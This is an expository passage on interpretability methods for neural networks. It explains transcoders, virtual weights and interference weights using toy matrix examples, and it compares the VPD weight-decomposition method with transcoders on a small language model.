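APD, SPD and VPD all divide a network's existing weights. A transcoder replaces a layer, usually an MLP (the part of a transformer block that contains the neurons), with a wider one that is trained separately and whose parts don't have to sum to anything. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains that a transcoder learns to imitate how the MLP turns its input into its output.

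Each unit of a transcoder has a row that takes a weighted sum of the layer's input, a nonlinear function that sets this sum to zero on most inputs, and a column that writes the result to the layer's output. The transcoder is trained to approximate the MLP's output while keeping the number of active units small.

In GPT-2 small, the MLP's input and output are each 768 numbers long, so a neuron and a transcoder unit both have 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights. Leaving out biases, the totals are:

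| | Units | Weights per unit | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 3,072 | 1,536 | 4.7 million |
| Transcoder | 24,576 | 1,536 | 37.7 million |

The transcoder has eight times as many weights as the layer it imitates. But if 50 of its units are active on an input, only 76,800 of those weights affect the output.

### What the extra nonlinearities allow

The matrix 5I shows why a transcoder can have one full-strength piece per feature. A transcoder for this matrix can have three units, with rows v₁, v₂ and v₃, columns 5v₁, 5v₂ and 5v₃, and a ReLU between each row and its column. Without the ReLUs, the three pieces sum to 7.5I. On the input v₁, the rows give 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLUs set the negative values to zero, so the output is exactly 5v₁.

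The original matrix has no ReLUs at that point, so the three units compute a different function that matches the matrix's output when one feature is present. If v₁ and v₂ are both present at full strength, the units return half the correct output.

We also learn little about the layer from the number of units, because researchers choose it before training. Suppose a transcoder for 5I has units for evenly spaced directions around the plane and keeps only the most strongly activated one. Its error is at most 31 percent of the correct output with 10 units, 3 percent with 100, and 0.3 percent with 1,000. Adding units always lowers this maximum error, even though the matrix has only four weights and simply multiplies every vector by 5.

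Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a transcoder could even have a separate unit for every training input. They also argue that a wider replacement with different nonlinearities can compute things the original architecture can't. Good scores on common tests don't show that a replacement works the way the original layer does. Shi and colleagues cite a study of sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from many units, few of them active at once. In that study, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several tests.

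The replacement's design also matters. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a direct linear path from input to output alongside the units. For 5I, that path could hold the entire matrix, and the transcoder would need no units.

### Virtual weights

One can also expand a model's own weight matrix into connections between features without training a replacement. A virtual weight measures how strongly one feature affects another through the matrix. It is the dot product of the matrix's output for the first feature's direction with the direction used to read the second feature.

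For the matrix 5I, the virtual weight from each of the three features to itself is 5, and the virtual weight from each feature to either of the others is −2.5. The four real weights give nine virtual weights, which can't vary independently. Because v₁, v₂ and v₃ sum to zero, the three virtual weights into any feature sum to zero for every matrix. Changing a single −2.5 to zero would make the virtual weights into that feature sum to 2.5, so no two-by-two matrix has those virtual weights.

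A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with 10,000 features on each side has 100 million virtual weights but only one million real ones. One can choose at most a million of the virtual weights freely, and these determine the rest.

Virtual weights also add up to more than the matrix if one turns them back into pieces of it. Each piece is the virtual weight times the second feature's direction times the first feature's row. For 5I, the nine pieces sum to 11.25I, because the factor of 1.5 now applies twice, once for the input features and once for the output features. In the larger example, the pieces sum to 100 times the matrix if the directions are evenly spread.

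### Intended connections and interference

Many virtual weights exist only because feature directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these unwanted connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note they describe as very preliminary. They first study them in a toy network of the kind Elhage and colleagues used. It stores 100 features in 20 dimensions and reads them back with ReLUs.

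Olah and colleagues treat this network as 100 circuits, each copying one feature to its own output. Its 2,000 real weights, not counting biases, produce 10,000 virtual weights. Only 100 of these are intended, and the rest are interference. When the team trained two such networks from different random starting points, the intended weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

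All the intended connections in this network have the same target strength, which makes them easier to pick out. In an earlier study of a language model, intended and interference weights overlapped in size. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues trained a second network with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Its outputs depend on random combinations of inputs, with strengths between 0 and 1. Based on their description, only about 205 of its 16,384 virtual weights should be intended.

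A smaller example shows why size fails to separate the two kinds. Suppose feature 1 should affect output 1 with strength 1, and feature 2 should affect output 2 with strength 0.2. The matrix reads each feature along that feature's own direction, and the two directions have a dot product of 0.5:

| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 1 (intended) | 0.5 (interference) |
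| To output 2 | 0.1 (interference) | 0.2 (intended) |

Keeping only the virtual weights above 0.3 would keep an interference weight and discard an intended one. Choosing different rows would avoid the interference in this example, but when there are more features than dimensions, no choice of rows avoids it for every feature.

A more reliable test is to remove one virtual weight at a time and measure whether the network's error rises. Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if removing it raised the error by more than 0.0001. This takes too much computation for large models. With ten million features, fewer than some current transcoders have, there are 100 trillion pairs to test. So they tried estimates that need less computation, such as a connection's average effect and how often it has any effect. These looked more promising when judged by how much of the useful effect they captured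 than by how many real weights they found.

### Adding weights or taking the largest

In an appendix, Olah and colleagues also question whether the weights of separate circuits add up. They once assumed so, but now think the weights may sometimes combine more like an entry-by-entry maximum, leaving aside complications with signs. In their example, two features share one dimension as +1 and −1, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 does this. If each feature's circuit has its own copy of that weight, the copies sum to 4, but their maximum is 2.

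Taking the maximum of each entry instead of the sum would also fix the earlier example, in which full copies of the weights, (4, 0) and (4, 6), summed to (8, 6), because the maximum is (4, 6). But it doesn't work for 5I, because the largest bottom-right entry among the three pieces is 3.75 and the matrix has 5 there.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that one could call the shared weight of 2 a single component, but they find this less natural when features share weights only partly, as in their second toy network. The doubling example rules out an exact sum with one full-strength component per feature, but treating the weight as a single component still gives an exact sum. Those who accept that the two features don't have separate circuits there can therefore still hold Bushnaq's position.

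### Interference in a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million weights. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 units and kept the transcoder's errors as a separate correction, so the expanded model gave exactly the same output as the original. They calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, transcoder units and predictions. There were 331 million, more than 100 times the number of real weights.

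One of them concerns the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model processes in pieces. After the piece "IN", the correct next piece is "E". The largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to the predictions instead favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only make predictions worse, but other paths outweigh it so consistently that it has almost no effect.

Size isn't always misleading. For a unit that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights favour pieces of Chinese characters and are helpful. Across the model, though, Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful virtual weights at every size. Estimating how much each one changes the model's predictions worked much better. The most effective virtual weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and removing the least effective ones did little damage:

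| Share kept | Virtual weights kept | Increase in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

The model performed much worse when only 1 percent of the virtual weights were kept, which is about as many as the original has real weights. In a random sample, 48 percent of virtual weights reduced the prediction error on average. Keeping 90 percent of the total benefit would require an estimated 2.4 percent of all virtual weights, or about 8 million, nearly three times the number of real weights. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder units are the wrong parts for describing this model, and that other parts would need fewer connections.

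Removing one virtual weight usually doesn't correspond to any change in the original weights, for the same reason as in the 5I example. Decompositions whose components sum exactly to the original weights are also subject to interference. Turner and colleagues note that virtual weights can be calculated between the components of APD or VPD, and they expect similar interference there.

### VPD compared with transcoders

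Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder on their 67-million-parameter language model. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. Each unit in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. The researchers replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the prediction error rose for a given number of active parts.

The result could depend on how one counts the parts, because they differ in size. In this model, a per-layer unit has 1,536 weights, while a VPD piece of an MLP matrix and a cross-layer unit that writes to all four layers each have 3,840. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted active parts per matrix or transcoder, active parts per MLP output, and total active parameters. VPD increased error less by all three measures.

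This comparison favours VPD, as the researchers acknowledge, because they trained it to preserve the model's final output and trained the transcoders to match each layer's activations. When they gave the methods the same objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison. Its remaining advantage was that its performance depended less on the training objective, whereas transcoders did well on the objective used to train them but worse on others.

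The methods also differed in feature splitting. Both kinds of transcoder used more units when the researchers raised the number available from about 4,000 to 32,000. The researchers report that the extra units split existing features rather than represented new ones. VPD's number of live subcomponents stayed roughly constant, though that may only mean that VPD can't find more.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared interpretability using the same kind of odd-one-out test that *Weights Read and Write Features* applied to Gemma-2-2B. VPD scored better than transcoders trained on the final output. It scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer once the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1.

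VPD's developers ran all these comparisons on one small model. The less favourable result, on Gemma-2-2B, came from outside researchers with a competing method. Neither set of results shows which approach works better on large models.

### Following a prediction and changing the weights

The two approaches suit different questions. Transcoders are useful for finding which features led to a particular prediction. The effect of one unit on another is the first unit's activation, which changes with the input, times a virtual weight, which stays fixed. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* applies this to the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years with a later year. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, describes how researchers combine such effects into a graph for a single prompt. Restricting the graph to active features leaves out the many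 virtual weights that play no part in that prediction.

But such a graph describes the replacement, and the original network may reach the same answer differently. With VPD, researchers can test each step by removing pieces of the real weights. For example, the language model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues traced this prediction to two main paths. One carries information about femaleness from "princess" to the next word, and the other detects the verb "lost" and favours a pronoun.

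Six pieces along these paths were enough to raise the probability of "her" to 0.895 when the researchers removed everything else. But the probability fell below 0.0005 when a search for harmful ablations could restore parts of the other pieces. A larger set of 150 pieces kept it at 0.443 under the same kind of test. The six pieces show where the main information travels, but they leave out the pieces that suppress competing predictions.

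An exact sum is also better suited to testing what a change in the weights would do. Removing one rank-one piece from the last layer's attention output matrix changed the model's top prediction from "her" to "his". The edited model is an ordinary network of the same size, which one can save and run without VPD. Switching off a transcoder unit changes only the replacement, so to get the same effect in the original, one has to correct its activations while it runs or search for new weights.

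Switching off a component may have an effect that no change to the layer's weights can reproduce. A transcoder for the matrix 5I has a unit for v₁ that can be switched off without affecting v₂ or v₃ when either is present alone, but no change to the matrix does the same. A decomposition that sums exactly to 5I and keeps it as a single component does not describe the three features separately, but any removal it allows can be made by changing the matrix.
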